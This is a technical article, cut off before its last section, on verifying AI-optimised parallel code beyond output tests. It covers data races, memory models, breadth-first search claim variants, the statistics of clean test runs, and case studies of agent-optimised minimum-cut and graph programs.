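# Checking AI-written parallel code beyond unit tests: sanitisers, race detection and formal verification

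## Data races, memory errors and what a correct parallel program is

A parallel program divides its work among several threads, which are streams of instructions that run at the same time and share one memory. Sharing memory lets threads pass results to each other quickly, but it also lets one thread overwrite data that another is still using. This mistake may appear only when two threads access the same data within a few nanoseconds of each other.

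AI agents now write and speed up parallel programs, and people usually accept the changes because the outputs match. In *Agentic Algorithm Engineering* (2026), an agent worked on parallel code for minimum cuts (the cheapest set of connections whose removal splits a network in two). It tried 44 changes and kept 23. It kept a change only if the new code had a lower geometric mean running time over 53 test networks, finished on all of them, and reported the same minimum cut as the old code. These tests cover particular runs on particular inputs, but a reviewer deciding whether to merge such a change into a program other people use has to consider every future run.

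### Threads, schedules and data races

The steps within a single thread run in a known order, but the order of steps across threads is not fixed. One particular order of all the steps is called a schedule, or interleaving. The operating system and hardware can produce a different schedule on each run, and even small programs have far more schedules than anyone could test.

In *You Don't Know Jack About Shared Variables or Memory Models*, Hans Boehm and Sarita Adve consider two threads that increase a shared counter `x` with `x++`. This single statement has three steps: read `x`, add one, and write the result back. If both threads read 7 before either writes, both write 8, and one count is lost. Boehm and Adve saw real code lose about half its counts this way. An atomic operation prevents the loss because it appears to other threads as a single step. Processors offer atomic addition. They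 also offer compare-and-swap, which writes a new value only if the location still holds an expected value, and reports whether it did.

Threads order their work by synchronising, for example when one thread releases a lock and another then takes it, or when all of them wait at a barrier until the last arrives. An event *happens before* another if it comes earlier in the same thread, or if a chain of such synchronisation leads from the first to the second. If neither event happens before the other, they are unordered, even if one occurs first on a given run. The C++ working draft, in its chapter *6 Basics [basic]*, defines a data race as two threads accessing the same memory location when at least one access is a write, at least one is not atomic, and neither happens before the other. The documentation of LLVM's *ThreadSanitizer*, a tool that detects data races, gives a minimal example. The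 main program starts a thread that stores 42 in a global variable. The main program then stores 43 in the same variable before waiting for the thread to finish.

A race condition is broader than a data race and covers any behaviour whose correctness depends on timing. If two customers each check that the last seat is free and then each book it, that is a race condition even if every access to the booking record was atomic. Much variation in timing is harmless. *Nondeterminism is Unavoidable, but Data Races are Pure Evil* (Boehm, 2012) gives the example of threads that atomically increase a shared counter. The order of the increases differs from run to run, but the difference can't be observed as long as the program reads the counter only after the threads have finished.

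Compilers and processors reorder memory accesses for speed, so a parallel program may not behave as if its threads simply took turns executing steps. A memory model defines which values a read may return when threads share memory. Boehm and Adve show why such rules are needed with an example in which one thread initialises `x` and then sets a flag `done`, while a second thread loops until `done` is set and then reads `x`. Because nothing inside the loop changes `done`, a compiler may read it only once, before the loop. If the flag was not yet set, the second thread loops forever. Even if the compiler leaves the loop unchanged, an ARM processor may make the write to `done` visible before the write to `x`, so the second thread may read an uninitialised value.

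In C and C++, a program behaves as though its threads took turns, provided it has no data races and synchronises only with locks and the default kind of atomic operation. Any data race makes the program's behaviour undefined, which means the standard places no requirement on what it does.

Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes memory it does not validly hold. The usual violations are out-of-bounds access, such as writing past the end of an array, and use after free, which is access to memory the program has already given back. Ralf Jung argues in *There is no memory safety without thread safety* (2025) that the distinction people tend to draw between memory safety and thread safety is not much use, and that the property worth wanting is the absence of undefined behaviour. The definitions of C and C++ support him, because out-of-bounds writes and data races are both undefined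 behaviour in those languages.

### One search, three ways to mark a vertex

A graph is a set of vertices joined by edges. Breadth-first search (BFS) finds how many edges separate a source vertex from each of the others. It works level by level. For example, it follows every edge from the vertices at distance 4, called the *frontier*, and any vertex it has not visited before is at distance 5. In a parallel version, the threads divide the frontier among themselves.

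```c
// One level. Each thread takes a share of the frontier.
for each vertex u in this thread's share:
    for each neighbour v of u:
        if (claim(v)) {
            dist[v] = level + 1;
            next[atomic_fetch_add(&count, 1)] = v;
        }
// Barrier: all threads finish the level before any starts the next.
```

The queue `next` has *n* slots for a graph of *n* vertices, which is enough if each vertex enters it only once. That depends on `claim`, which should return true exactly once per vertex.

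```c
// Variant A: one byte per vertex, ordinary reads and writes
bool claim(int v) {
    if (visited[v]) return false;
    visited[v] = 1;
    return true;
}

// Variant B: one bit per vertex, 64 to a word, ordinary reads and writes
bool claim(int v) {
    uint64_t mask = 1ULL << (v % 64);
    if (words[v / 64] & mask) return false;
    words[v / 64] |= mask;
    return true;
}

// Variant C: one atomic byte per vertex
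bool claim(int v) {
    unsigned char expected = 0;
    return atomic_compare_exchange_strong(&visited[v], &expected, 1);
}
```

Variant A checks the flag and then sets it in a separate step. If two frontier vertices share the neighbour `v`, two threads can both read 0 before either writes 1, so both claim `v`. They write the same number to `dist[v]`, so the distance is correct, but `v` enters the queue twice. Usually this only causes some repeated work, but it can also overflow the queue. Suppose a graph has a source, two vertices *a* and *b* next to it, and 1,000 further vertices each joined to both *a* and *b*, and the queue has 1,003 slots. If one thread handles *a* while another handles *b*, together they can add as many as 2,000 entries for the same 1,000 neighbours, and four duplicates are enough to cause a write past the end of the array.

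*A Work-Efficient Parallel Breadth-First Search Algorithm* (Leiserson and Schardl, 2010) uses this check-then-set pattern, with the comment "benign race" beside the line that writes the distance. Duplicates do no damage in that program because the next level is stored in a "bag", a collection of trees that grows as vertices arrive. An agent that replaced the bag with a faster flat array would keep the race but remove what made it harmless.

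How often two threads add the same vertex to the frontier depends on the graph. Bhaskar and Kanakagiri (2025), in *Performance-Driven Optimization of Parallel Breadth-First Search*, removed the compare-and-swap from a BFS to count the resulting duplicates. On ten of their thirteen graphs, duplicates made up less than 1% of the frontier on average. On a nearest-neighbour graph, they made up 31.6%. Most of those came from late levels with tiny frontiers, where idle threads could do the extra work.

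Variant B saves memory but introduces a worse fault. Suppose vertices 3 and 5 are both at distance 5, and their shared word still holds 0. Two threads read the 0. One sets bit 3 and writes back 8, then the other sets bit 5 and writes back 32. The word ends as 32 instead of 40, so vertex 3 looks unvisited although its distance is already recorded. Two levels later, the search follows an edge from a neighbour back to vertex 3, finds its bit clear, and overwrites the 5 with a 7. The vertices beyond vertex 3 still get the right distances, because vertex 3 was also processed at its proper turn in the queue. The result is one wrong entry in an array that may hold millions, or no wrong entry if no later edge leads back to vertex 3.

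The fault in variant B is easy to overlook because the two threads were working on different vertices, but a race depends on whether they access the same memory location. The C and C++ standards have treated neighbouring bytes as separate locations since 2011, though Boehm and Adve point out that older rules let a compiler update one small field by rewriting the whole word around it. Bits that a program packs into a word by hand share a location. The Intel patent *Cache and/or Socket Sensitive Multi-Processor Cores Breadth-First Traversal* (Satish, Kim and colleagues, 2013) describes the lost bit and a repair that uses no atomic read-modify-write. The repair treats a clear bit as meaning "perhaps visited" and checks the stored distance before writing a new one. This keeps the distances correct, but two threads can still find the distance missing at the same moment, so duplicates remain possible.

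In variant C, the compare-and-swap makes the check and the update one step. It returns `true` to exactly one thread for each vertex over the whole search, so at most *n* entries reach the queue and only one thread writes a given distance. The barrier orders each level's writes before the next level's reads. The breadth-first search *Tutorial* for Ligra, a framework for parallel graph code, uses compare-and-swap in the same way because, as in variant A, a vertex may have several neighbours on the frontier at once.

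Programmers often refine variant C by first checking the flag with an ordinary read and attempting the compare-and-swap only if the flag is clear. This avoids many slow compare-and-swaps but brings the data race back, because the ordinary read conflicts with another thread's atomic write. Bhaskar and Kanakagiri's compare-and-swap baseline has such a read. The locking version that Leiserson and Schardl call free of data races also tests the distance once before taking the lock, which is a race under today's C++ definition if the distance is an ordinary variable. Making the first read atomic removes the race in both programs.

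### Four claims under one word

A reviewer who calls parallel code "correct" may mean that it makes no memory errors, has no data races, gives the right answer on every schedule, or always finishes. Small changes to the search produce programs that meet some of these conditions but not others.

If variant A's ordinary read and write of the flag are replaced with an atomic read followed by an atomic write, and its writes to `dist[v]` are also made atomic, the program has no data race. Two threads can still both read 0 and the queue can still overflow, so a program without data races can have a memory error. Variant B with the same changes and a large enough queue has neither a data race nor a memory error, but it can still lose a bit and return a wrong distance. The original variant A with a large enough queue has a data race, yet it returns correct distances on every schedule, provided that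 the compiler translates it literally.

Termination is a separate property from all of these. If one thread leaves the search early while the others wait for it at the barrier, the program hangs without a memory error, a data race or a wrong answer. Variant B has other faults, but it does terminate when compiled literally. Every value a thread writes to a word contains the bits that were set when the level began, plus the thread's own. Each level that claims any vertex therefore leaves at least one more bit permanently set, so the search runs out of bits to set after at most *n* levels.

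Checking that the program gives the right answer requires a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Here, the specification is that `dist[v]` is the smallest number of edges on any path from the source to `v`. A tool can look for data races or out-of-bounds accesses without a specification, so those two properties are much easier to check automatically. For the same reason, a clean result on both does not show whether the distances are correct.

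### Why graph code attracts races

In dense matrix multiplication, a programmer can give each thread its own block of the result so that no two threads write to the same place. A graph search can't be divided this way because it is an irregular algorithm, meaning that its memory accesses depend on its input data. Which threads will collide on which vertex becomes known only as the search runs. Guarding every vertex with an atomic operation is safe, but collisions are rare on most graphs, so nearly all of that protection is unnecessary. When two threads do collide, they also write the same distance, so the stored value doesn't depend on which one writes last.

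Some parallel breadth-first search (BFS) algorithms deliberately avoid atomic operations. *Trading Redundant Work Against Atomic Operations On Large Shared Memory Parallel Systems* describes BFS work queues, on machines with up to 64 cores, that use plain reads and writes instead of atomic updates and allow some work to be repeated. Tithi, Matani and colleagues (2013), in *Avoiding locks and atomic instructions in shared-memory parallel BFS using optimistic parallelization*, let conflicting operations run and deal with any inconsistency afterwards.

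Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026) write in *ParEVO*, a system for generating parallel code on irregular data, that language models asked to parallelise a graph traversal often wrap an ordinary BFS in a parallel loop without handling the races on the visited array. The result may look just like variant A, so a reader cannot tell from the flag alone whether anybody has checked that duplicates are harmless.

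### The dispute over "benign" races

Programmers call a data race benign when they believe that it cannot affect the result. Leiserson and Schardl defend the race in their program by arguing that both threads write the same distance, that a duplicate only adds running time, and that locks slowed the program down. However, they could not analyse the running time of the racy version, and proved their bound for the version with locks. Oracle's documentation gives a similar argument for a check-then-set on a shared flag, where a second thread may repeat the work without changing the final result. This argument relies on such stores being atomic "on current architectures".

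All of this is reasoning about machine instructions, but a C++ compiler does not have to produce the instructions the programmer imagined. It may assume that no other thread interferes between two synchronisation points. *How to Miscompile Programs with "Benign" Data Races* (Boehm, 2011) extended this argument to threads that write identical values, and Boehm later summarised the result in his slides as "Even redundant writes can fail." In Variant A, for example, a compiler may legally implement `dist[v] = level + 1` by storing `level` in `dist[v]` and then adding one to it in place. If two threads both store and then both add, `dist[v]` ends up as `level + 2`. A compiler has little reason to do this to such a simple line, but the standard allows it because it would not change the behaviour of a program without data races.

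A race can also cause a memory error. In an example from Boehm's *Why Undefined Semantics for C++ Data Races?*, a thread copies a shared variable into a local one, checks that the copy is below 2, does some lengthy work, and then uses the copy to choose an entry in a table of jump addresses. The compiler, short of registers, discards the copy and rereads the shared variable instead. It also drops the bounds test on the table because the program has already checked the value. Each optimisation is reasonable by itself, but if another thread has meanwhile changed the variable to 5, the program jumps to whatever address lies beyond the end of the table. Boehm says that it is hard to make existing compilers do this, but that compiler writers will not promise it can never happen, and that ruling it out would mean redesigning much of their optimisers.

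This is why C and C++ treat no data race as harmless. Boehm adds that a programmer who intends a race can declare the variable atomic, which makes the intent clear to both the compiler and the next reader. According to Mozilla's engineering blog, a programmer can correctly judge a race benign in machine code, but hardly ever in C or C++ source, because another compiler, or a later version of the same one, can generate different code.

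Some projects tolerate such races. The Linux kernel must often work outside the C standard, as LWN explains, and its developers maintain their own memory model, which has to account for particular compilers and compiler options. A small graph library has nobody to maintain such a model. Bhaskar and Kanakagiri admit that their non-atomic BFS is technically undefined behaviour, and advise using it only where the hardware gives the necessary guarantees and compiler optimisations will not interfere. On large-diameter graphs, it ran faster than their baseline on an Intel machine but not on an AMD one.

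Plain accesses gain variant A little speed over atomic ones, because the slow part of variant C is the compare-and-swap, not the atomic reads and writes. According to Boehm, atomic reads on x86 processors, and atomic writes with anything less than the strictest ordering, constrain the compiler only mildly, and he expects them to produce much the same machine code as a race that happens to work. A programmer who prefers duplicates to compare-and-swap can therefore avoid the data race by keeping variant A's two steps, making each access atomic and sizing the queue for the duplicates.

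Whether one accepts benign races also affects how one scores race detectors. A false positive is a reported error that is not real, and a false negative is a real error that goes unreported. Anyone who accepts benign races will count a report on variant A as a false positive, but under the C++ rules the report is correct. One reason Boehm gives for the strict rule is that a detector does not have to guess which races the programmer intended. Detectors also make mistakes that are errors on either view. LLVM warns that ThreadSanitizer may miss races or report false ones when part of a program, such as a prebuilt library, was compiled without its checks.

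A sound verifier accepts a program only if a given property holds on every run its model covers. It therefore has no false negatives within that model, but to achieve this it often rejects programs that do satisfy the property. Acceptance guarantees only that property. A sound verifier for data races would reject variants A and B as they stand, but it could accept variant A once every shared access was atomic, even if its queue still overflowed.

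## Why repeated correct outputs are weak evidence

Each run of a parallel program follows only one of many possible schedules. If *m* threads take *n* steps each, there are `(mn)!` ways to order all the steps. Each thread's own steps have a fixed order, which leaves `(mn)! / (n!)^m` possible schedules. Musuvathi and Qadeer give this formula in *Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* and point out that it grows exponentially with the number of steps. Two threads of 10 steps each have 184,756 possible schedules, and three have about 5.6 trillion.

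These totals overstate the difficulty of testing, because many schedules differ only in the order of steps that do not affect each other. In variant A of the search, for example, two threads claim the same vertex only if each reads the vertex's flag before the other has written it, and the order of their other steps hardly matters. Schedules are also not equally likely. The difficulty of testing therefore depends on the probability that a run follows a schedule that spoils the output. *Scalable Thread-Safety Analysis of Java Classes with CodeQL* (2025) notes that even tests designed to expose threading errors can miss an error if the scheduler never runs the interleaving that triggers it.

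This probability can be very small. Suppose 5 nanoseconds pass between reading a flag and writing it, and two threads reach the same vertex at independent random moments within the same millisecond. The chance that they collide is about 1 in 100,000.

### What a clean run rules out

If a fault makes the output wrong with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, *k* runs all pass with probability `(1 - p)^k`. The table gives this probability for several failure rates. It includes five runs because Yang and colleagues test each ParEVO-generated program five times, and 53 because *Agentic Algorithm Engineering* uses 53 test networks.

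| Failure rate per run | All 5 runs pass | All 53 runs pass | All 1,000 runs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 0.4% | almost never |
| 1% | 95% | 59% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 95% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.995% | 99.95% | 99% |

The same formula shows how high the failure rate could be after a series of clean runs. The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which all *k* runs would still pass 5% of the time. It equals `1 - 0.05^(1/k)`. Five clean runs give a bound of about 45%, and 53 give about 5.5%. For large *k* the bound is close to 3/*k*, so it takes about three million clean runs to show, at this confidence level, that a program fails less than once in a million runs.

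The agent ran each of 53 different networks once per experiment, so the bound for 53 runs applies to the average failure rate over those networks. Any single network has only one clean run, which gives a bound of 95% on its failure rate.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that they represent the conditions in which people will use the program. Both assumptions are doubtful when the same machine runs the same compiled program on a fixed set of inputs. The threads may have similar timing each time, so five runs may provide little more information than one. And if users have different machines or graphs, their failure rate may be higher than the one the tests measure, no matter how many times the tests run.

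*Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*, by Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, describes a fault that escaped repeated testing. A test of a Microsoft concurrency library hung one night after many months without a failure. The test ran several hundred times each night, which suggests tens of thousands of clean runs before the first failure. When the researchers reran it under the ordinary scheduler, it always finished. They then used a tool that controls the schedule, which tried 6,737 interleavings in just over twenty seconds and found a deadlock, in which threads wait for each other forever. The deadlock occurred only if one thread paused just after registering for a set of tasks and another paused midway through cancelling them. The ordinary runs probably outnumbered the 6,737 controlled ones, but many of them may have followed nearly the same schedule.

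### Choosing the fastest program that passes

An optimising agent usually tests many candidate programs and keeps a fast one. Suppose half of the candidates have a race that spoils 1% of runs and the other half have no fault. By Bayes' rule, the share of racy programs among those that pass five runs is:

```text
0.5 × 0.951 / (0.5 × 0.951 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.487
```

The tests have lowered the share of racy programs only from 50% to about 49%. Even 53 runs would lower it only to 37%.

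Choosing by speed can then raise the share of racy programs again. Suppose the agent compares two candidates that passed five runs, and that a racy program runs faster than a sound one 70% of the time. The agent will choose a racy program about 59% of the time. If racy programs are always faster and four candidates have passed, it will choose a racy one 93% of the time. ParEVO rejects candidates that fail its tests and then ranks the rest by running time. *OptiML* (Bhattacharjee, Ping and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for graphics-processor code, with a reward that depends mainly on speed.

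The strength of this effect depends on how much time is saved by leaving out synchronisation. Leiserson and Schardl found that putting a lock on each vertex typically more than doubled the running time of their breadth-first search. When Yang and colleagues trained a model to use ready-made parallel operations, the share of its graph programs that passed the tests rose from 42% to 76%, but their average speedup fell from about 22 times to 14 times. They attribute the lower speedup to the model avoiding risky atomic operations. On an AMD machine, however, Bhaskar and Kanakagiri's search without compare-and-swap was no faster than their baseline, so choosing by speed there would not have favoured the racy version.

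A large search also makes it more likely that a seriously faulty program will pass repeated tests. A program that fails half of its runs has a 3% chance of passing five in a row. But if an agent tries 100 such programs, there is a 96% chance that at least one passes all five.

### Races that leave the output correct

A race causes a test to fail only if the threads access the same data at the same time, this corrupts some data, and the corruption changes the output that the test compares. Otherwise, the program returns the right answer despite the race.

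In variant A, the threads may collide on almost every run on a large graph. A test that compares distances will still pass on every one of a million runs, because both threads write the same distance, provided the queue is large enough and the compiler translates the code literally. The duplicates may not cause a noticeable slowdown either. On the eight graphs that Leiserson and Schardl tested, their program never examined more than 1% of the vertices and edges redundantly.

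The test can pass even when the queue overflows, because a write just past its end may land in memory the program is not using. The run then contains both a data race and a memory error, but its output is correct.

Whether a test detects damaged data also depends on what it compares. In the earlier example of variant B, the search lost a bit and changed the distance of vertex 3 from 5 to 7. A test that checks every distance would catch this, but one that only counts the vertices reached would miss it. A test that checks only the largest distance would also miss it if another vertex is at least 7 edges away. The minimum-cut experiments compare one number per network, so an error inside the program can leave the result unchanged.

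### Other processors, compilers and thread counts

A racy program's failure rate can change completely on another machine. In Boehm and Adve's example with the flag `done`, the compiler can create an endless loop, which a tester will probably notice soon. An Arm processor can also make the writes to `x` and `done` visible in the wrong order, but according to *You Don’t Know Jack About Shared Variables or Memory Models*, this happens infrequently and "may well be missed during testing".

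An x86 processor makes a thread's ordinary writes visible to other threads in the order the thread made them, and it also keeps ordinary reads in order. If the compiler keeps the order too, the waiting thread can't read an uninitialised `x` on x86. A million clean runs on an x86 machine would therefore put no bound on the failure rate on Arm. *Agentic Algorithm Engineering* ran all its tests on one AMD x86 machine and used a compiler option that tailors the machine code to the processor it is compiled on. Compiling the same source on another computer may produce different instructions with different timing. According to Musuvathi and colleagues, even adding a debugging statement can make a failure much rarer.

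The chance of a fault also depends on the number of threads. Four threads form 6 pairs that could collide, and 64 threads form 2,016. If every pair has the same small chance of colliding, a fault is about 336 times as likely with 64 threads. But more threads do not always make a fault easier to find. *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (2012) describes a kind of bug that appears only if one thread runs after another and a third does not run in between. A busy third thread may hide such a bug.

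### What heavier testing can do

Testers can raise the failure rate deliberately. Yang and colleagues run ParEVO's candidates on inputs of about 10 million vertices, and argue that this exposes hidden concurrency bugs. This is a reasonable expectation for faults that can occur at any vertex. If two threads have a 1 in 100,000 chance of colliding at each of 10 million vertices, there will be about 100 collisions per run. A search that loses 100 bits in this way will probably return at least one wrong distance. But a fault in code that runs only once, such as the code that shuts the threads down, gets no more chances to appear on a larger graph.

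Running more threads than the machine has processor cores also helps expose races, because the operating system must then pause some threads to run others. If it pauses a thread between reading a flag and writing it, the gap between the two can grow from a few nanoseconds to milliseconds. Some races are easy to detect without this. Boehm and Adve's unprotected counter lost about half its counts, so a single test would have exposed the race.

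Known concurrency bugs also tend to be simple. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020) cites an earlier study in which 96% of such bugs needed no more than two threads to appear, and 66% of the non-deadlock bugs involved only one variable. Musuvathi and Qadeer found nine new bugs in real programs, each needing at most two preemptions, where the scheduler interrupts a running thread to run another. Many schedules can therefore expose the same bug, but a test must still interrupt the threads in the right places, and four threads of 10,000 steps each allow about 800 million ways to place two interruptions. Both studies also cover only known bugs, which may be simpler than the ones still hidden.

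Stress testing, which runs a program under heavy load for a long time, also does not measure how much it has covered. Musuvathi and Qadeer write that even after days of testing, the fraction of schedules explored is unknown and probably very low. *CHESS*, a paper on the schedule-controlling tool that found the deadlock, reports many new bugs in systems that had already been stress tested for months. Randomised schedulers that give every interleaving some chance of running address part of this problem.

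A wrong output shows that something is wrong, provided the expected answer was right. Correct outputs show that the program worked on those inputs, with that compiled code and on that machine. If the runs were independent, they also put a statistical upper bound on how often the program gives wrong answers under the same conditions, but not on how often it has a data race or writes outside an array. *Agentic Algorithm Engineering* describes its 53 matching results as "validation, not proof".

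Output tests can also find faults that a race detector will miss. A race detector reports nothing for the version of variant B with only atomic reads and writes, but comparing that version's distances with those from a simple sequential search can reveal a lost bit.

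## Agents that sped up parallel graph code, and how their work was checked

Comparing outputs works best on sequential code, which normally behaves the same way every time it runs on the same input. In *Evaluating Efficiency and Novelty of LLM-Generated Code for Graph Analysis* (2025), Barati Nia, Dindoost and Bader gave eight language models a C program for graph analysis and asked each for the fastest sequential routine it could write to count triangles. A triangle is a set of three vertices all joined to each other. All eight routines compiled, but three gave the wrong count. A single run on the largest test graph, which has 101,930,789 triangles, was enough to expose all three errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash's routine reported exactly three times that number and DeepSeek R1's exactly twice, presumably because they counted triangles more than once. Grok 3's routine found fewer than four million.

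The models also wrote routines for six graph problems without seeing existing solutions. A routine counted as ready to use if it compiled unchanged, passed every test and finished in an acceptable time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT o3 produced ready-to-use routines for one of the six problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 Extended for five. The tests could reveal wrong answers, crashes and very slow code, but could miss a memory error that didn't change the answer, such as when a program reads just past the end of an array and then ignores the value. Data races could not occur because every routine was sequential. Barati Nia and colleagues left parallel code to future work.

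### Claude Opus 5 on a minimum-cut program

A year later, Bader and five co-authors turned to parallel code in *Agentic Algorithm Engineering*. Their agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, worked on VieCut, an open-source C++ package for minimum cuts. VieCut's exact algorithm comes from *Shared-memory Exact Minimum Cuts* by Henzinger, Noe and Schulz (2018). All three had already tuned the program extensively by hand, and they also worked on the new study.

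VieCut shrinks a graph by merging vertices, and it records the smallest cut found so far. If every cut separating two vertices is at least as large as that one, the program can merge those vertices without losing a smaller cut. A fast heuristic finds the first cut, which in practice is almost always a minimum one. The exact phase then works in rounds until two vertices remain. In each round, threads search from random starting vertices for pairs to merge, and a contraction step builds the smaller graph.

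For each experiment, the agent formed a hypothesis about where the program was losing time and predicted how much a change would help. It then made one minimal change, ran the benchmark, and kept or reverted the change. It could rewrite anything in the target files, but it could not alter the benchmark, the input data or the measurement method. It logged failed experiments and the hypotheses behind them so that later experiments could build on them. A session on one thread produced 11 accepted changes from 16 experiments. A second session started from that code, ran on 32 threads, and produced 12 accepted changes from 28 experiments. Together, the two sessions cost about $350 in API usage.

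The average speedups depend heavily on the type of graph.

| Graphs | Speedup on 1 thread | Speedup on 32 threads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 real-world web and social graphs | 1.28 | 1.63 |
| 33 DIMACS core instances | 6.26 | 127 |
| All 53 | 3.44 | 21.49 |

The 32-thread figures leave out four DIMACS core instances that the original program could not solve, even with a terabyte of memory and two hours for each. These instances are artificial graphs that follow the designs of an algorithm-implementation challenge. A round usually removes a constant share of a graph's vertices, but on most of these graphs it may merge only a single pair, so the program needs thousands of rounds and repeats any wasted work in each. On one graph with 8,000 vertices and a minimum cut of about 160 million, VieCut rebuilt a queue of roughly 200 GiB in every round because it reserved space for each possible cut value.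 Replacing this queue with one sized by the number of vertices reduced the running time from 215 seconds to 3.5 seconds.

VieCut's speedup on web or social graphs is therefore likely to be closer to 1.63 than to 127. Even the 1.63 figure comes from graphs the agent used to tune the program, and the study did not test any others.

### What matching cut values can reveal

The changed code had to satisfy correctness assertions before each benchmark, as well as run faster on average and match the old cut values. The agent derived the assertions from the code, so if it misunderstood the code, both the change and the assertion meant to catch the error could be wrong. A person read all 23 accepted changes to check that they were correct. The study reports no run under a sanitiser or a race detector.

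The expected answers for the artificial graphs are well supported. For 16 of the 33, the way the graph was built fixes the minimum cut in advance. For each of the other 17, two implementations agreed on the answer, although for some graphs both implementations came from VieCut.

The comparison can miss errors in the exact phase because VieCut reports the smallest cut it has found at any point. By the time the exact phase begins, the heuristic has usually found a minimum cut, and the exact phase only has to confirm that no smaller one exists. A race could make the exact phase wrongly merge two vertices, which may hide the minimum cut from the rest of the search. The program would still report the right value if the heuristic had already found that cut.

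A race could also make the computed weight of a cut too low. When several edges merge into one, the program adds their weights, and if two threads add to the same total at once, one of the additions can be lost. This changes the reported value only if it brings some cut below the true minimum. On 11 of the 20 real-world graphs, the minimum cut is 1. Once the heuristic has found such a cut, a wrong merge can't change the answer because the cut is already recorded, and a lost addition can't change it because the merged edge still has a weight of at least 1.

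Some of the artificial graphs test the exact phase much harder. The interleaved-cycle graphs have a single cut of 2,000 and a very large number of cuts of 2,006. On the smallest of these graphs, the final 32-thread program skips the heuristic, so the exact phase must find the cut of 2,000 itself. A wrong merge across that cut would give too high a value, which the comparison would detect. It would also detect crashes and hangs on any of the 53 graphs, provided they occurred during the test.

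Changes that the agent accepted early were tested in more than 53 runs because they stayed in the code during later experiments. A change from the start of the 32-thread session could accumulate more than a thousand runs by the end, while the last accepted change had only 53 before the agent kept it. But if an early change had contained a rare race that first caused a wrong answer ten experiments later, the agent would probably have blamed the newest change and reverted it.

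### Accepted changes that affect shared data

Many of the accepted changes only save work within a single thread, for example by looking up a vertex's position in the queue once instead of twice. The changes below matter more to a reviewer looking for races and memory errors. The last column lists possible faults, none of which anyone found.

| Accepted change | Speedup | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
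| Try shared and private visited arrays, then keep the better | 1.175 | Two threads claim the same vertex |
| Divide contraction by merged vertex | 1.294 | Two threads write to the same list if the division is wrong |
| Merge in place instead of keeping every intermediate graph | 1.277 and 1.216 in two loops | A thread uses data that the program has overwritten or freed |
| Skip the heuristic on small graphs | 1.474 | An existing race in the exact phase gets more chances to matter |
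| Store flags as bytes instead of bits | 1.01 to 1.05 | None from sharing; separate bytes are safer than packed bits |

The visited array records which vertices a thread has already searched from. Threads that share one array can skip each other's vertices, which is several times faster on the real-world graphs. If each thread has its own array, every thread searches the whole graph and may find more pairs to merge, which is about ten times faster on the random graphs. The agent made the program alternate between the two settings in the first rounds and then keep the better one.

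In the published pseudocode for the shared setting, a thread reads the mark on a vertex and then sets it in a separate step, as in variant A of the breadth-first search, so two threads can search from the same vertex. This probably does not harm the algorithm, because every thread searches from every vertex when the arrays are private, and the proof that the merges are safe holds however the threads divide the search. The C++ program may still have a data race, depending on whether the marks are atomic, which the pseudocode does not specify.

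The contraction change removed a bottleneck. Previously, the threads divided the old vertices among themselves, so two threads could produce the same merged edge. They combined the weights in a shared hash table and then inserted the edges into the new graph inside a critical section, which only one thread may execute at a time. The agent divided the work by merged vertex instead, so each thread now builds the neighbour lists of its own merged vertices and adds up the weights in a private array.

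The program needs no lock there if the division is right, because no two threads write to the same entry. But if an indexing mistake gave the same merged vertex to two threads, they could overwrite each other's work. The program uses the new method only when the groups of merging vertices are of similar size, so a reviewer has to check both methods and the rule for choosing between them.

Merging in place could cause a use after free if the program still holds a pointer to an earlier graph. The original program kept every intermediate graph in memory, so such a pointer would still have pointed to valid data. Nothing in the study suggests that one exists. But the agent made this change in the single-threaded session, where no race could occur, even though it also affected the parallel loop. The code first ran on 32 threads in the next session.

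The agent replaced `std::vector<bool>`, a standard C++ container that stores each flag as a single bit, with bytes because extracting a bit takes extra instructions. This change also reduces risk. The reverse change is hypothetical here, but an agent trying to save memory could easily propose it. Packing a shared array of visited bytes into ordinary 64-bit words would cause the lost marks of variant B.

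VieCut's tests would probably not detect a lost mark. In VieCut's pseudocode, a lost mark only lets another thread search from the same vertex again, so the minimum cut would still match, and the agent would keep the change if it was faster.

*Agentic Algorithm Engineering* divides the accepted changes into two kinds. Some preserve the conditions of the published proofs. For example, the algorithm is correct for any valid starting bound, so skipping the heuristic cannot make it wrong. The rest change the implementation, and their correctness was checked by the assertions, the matching cuts and the human reading. The proofs cover the algorithm, so a program that follows it can still contain a data race or write outside an array. The main safeguard against those errors was the person who read the changes.

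### How ParEVO selects programs

ParEVO, which Yang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, searches for fast programs over up to 30 iterations. It scores each candidate by its running time.

```text
fitness = 0              if the program fails to compile or fails a test
fitness = 1 / (T + ε)    if it passes
```

For the next iteration, the language model receives the three fittest programs and five others chosen for variety. One measure of variety is how often a program uses locks or atomic operations. A program that synchronises very little can therefore stay in the pool if it passes the tests, even if it is slower than programs that synchronise more.

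It is unclear how ParEVO checks these candidates for data races. The paper's abstract lists race detectors among the tools that guide the repairs, and the method section says that a candidate gets a fitness of zero if "dynamic analysis" catches a race or deadlock, but neither names a tool. The abstract on the conference website mentions only compiler and profiler feedback. The README in ParEVO's code repository explains how to check outputs and measure running times, but does not mention a race detector. The tests the paper describes for the candidates are the five runs on graphs of about 10 million vertices.

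Yang and colleagues report in an appendix that they ran ThreadSanitizer on all 13,820 programs used to train their C++ models. It flagged about 150 possible races or runtime errors. They inspected 50 by hand and found no genuine data race. If the 50 were a random sample, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none even if seven of the 150 were genuine races. The result also depends on whether the inspectors counted "benign" races as genuine.

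They also reviewed 100 of the training programs and found that the tests executed every line, which they say ensured that "no parallel logic escaped verification". That conclusion is too strong, because a test can execute every line of variant A without two threads ever reaching the same vertex at the same time.

There is evidence that a race detector was run on the training programs, but none that one was run on the programs ParEVO later produced. The output tests and large inputs could expose wrong answers, crashes, and races that often corrupt the result, but they could miss races that are rare or leave the output unchanged.

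### Safer building blocks

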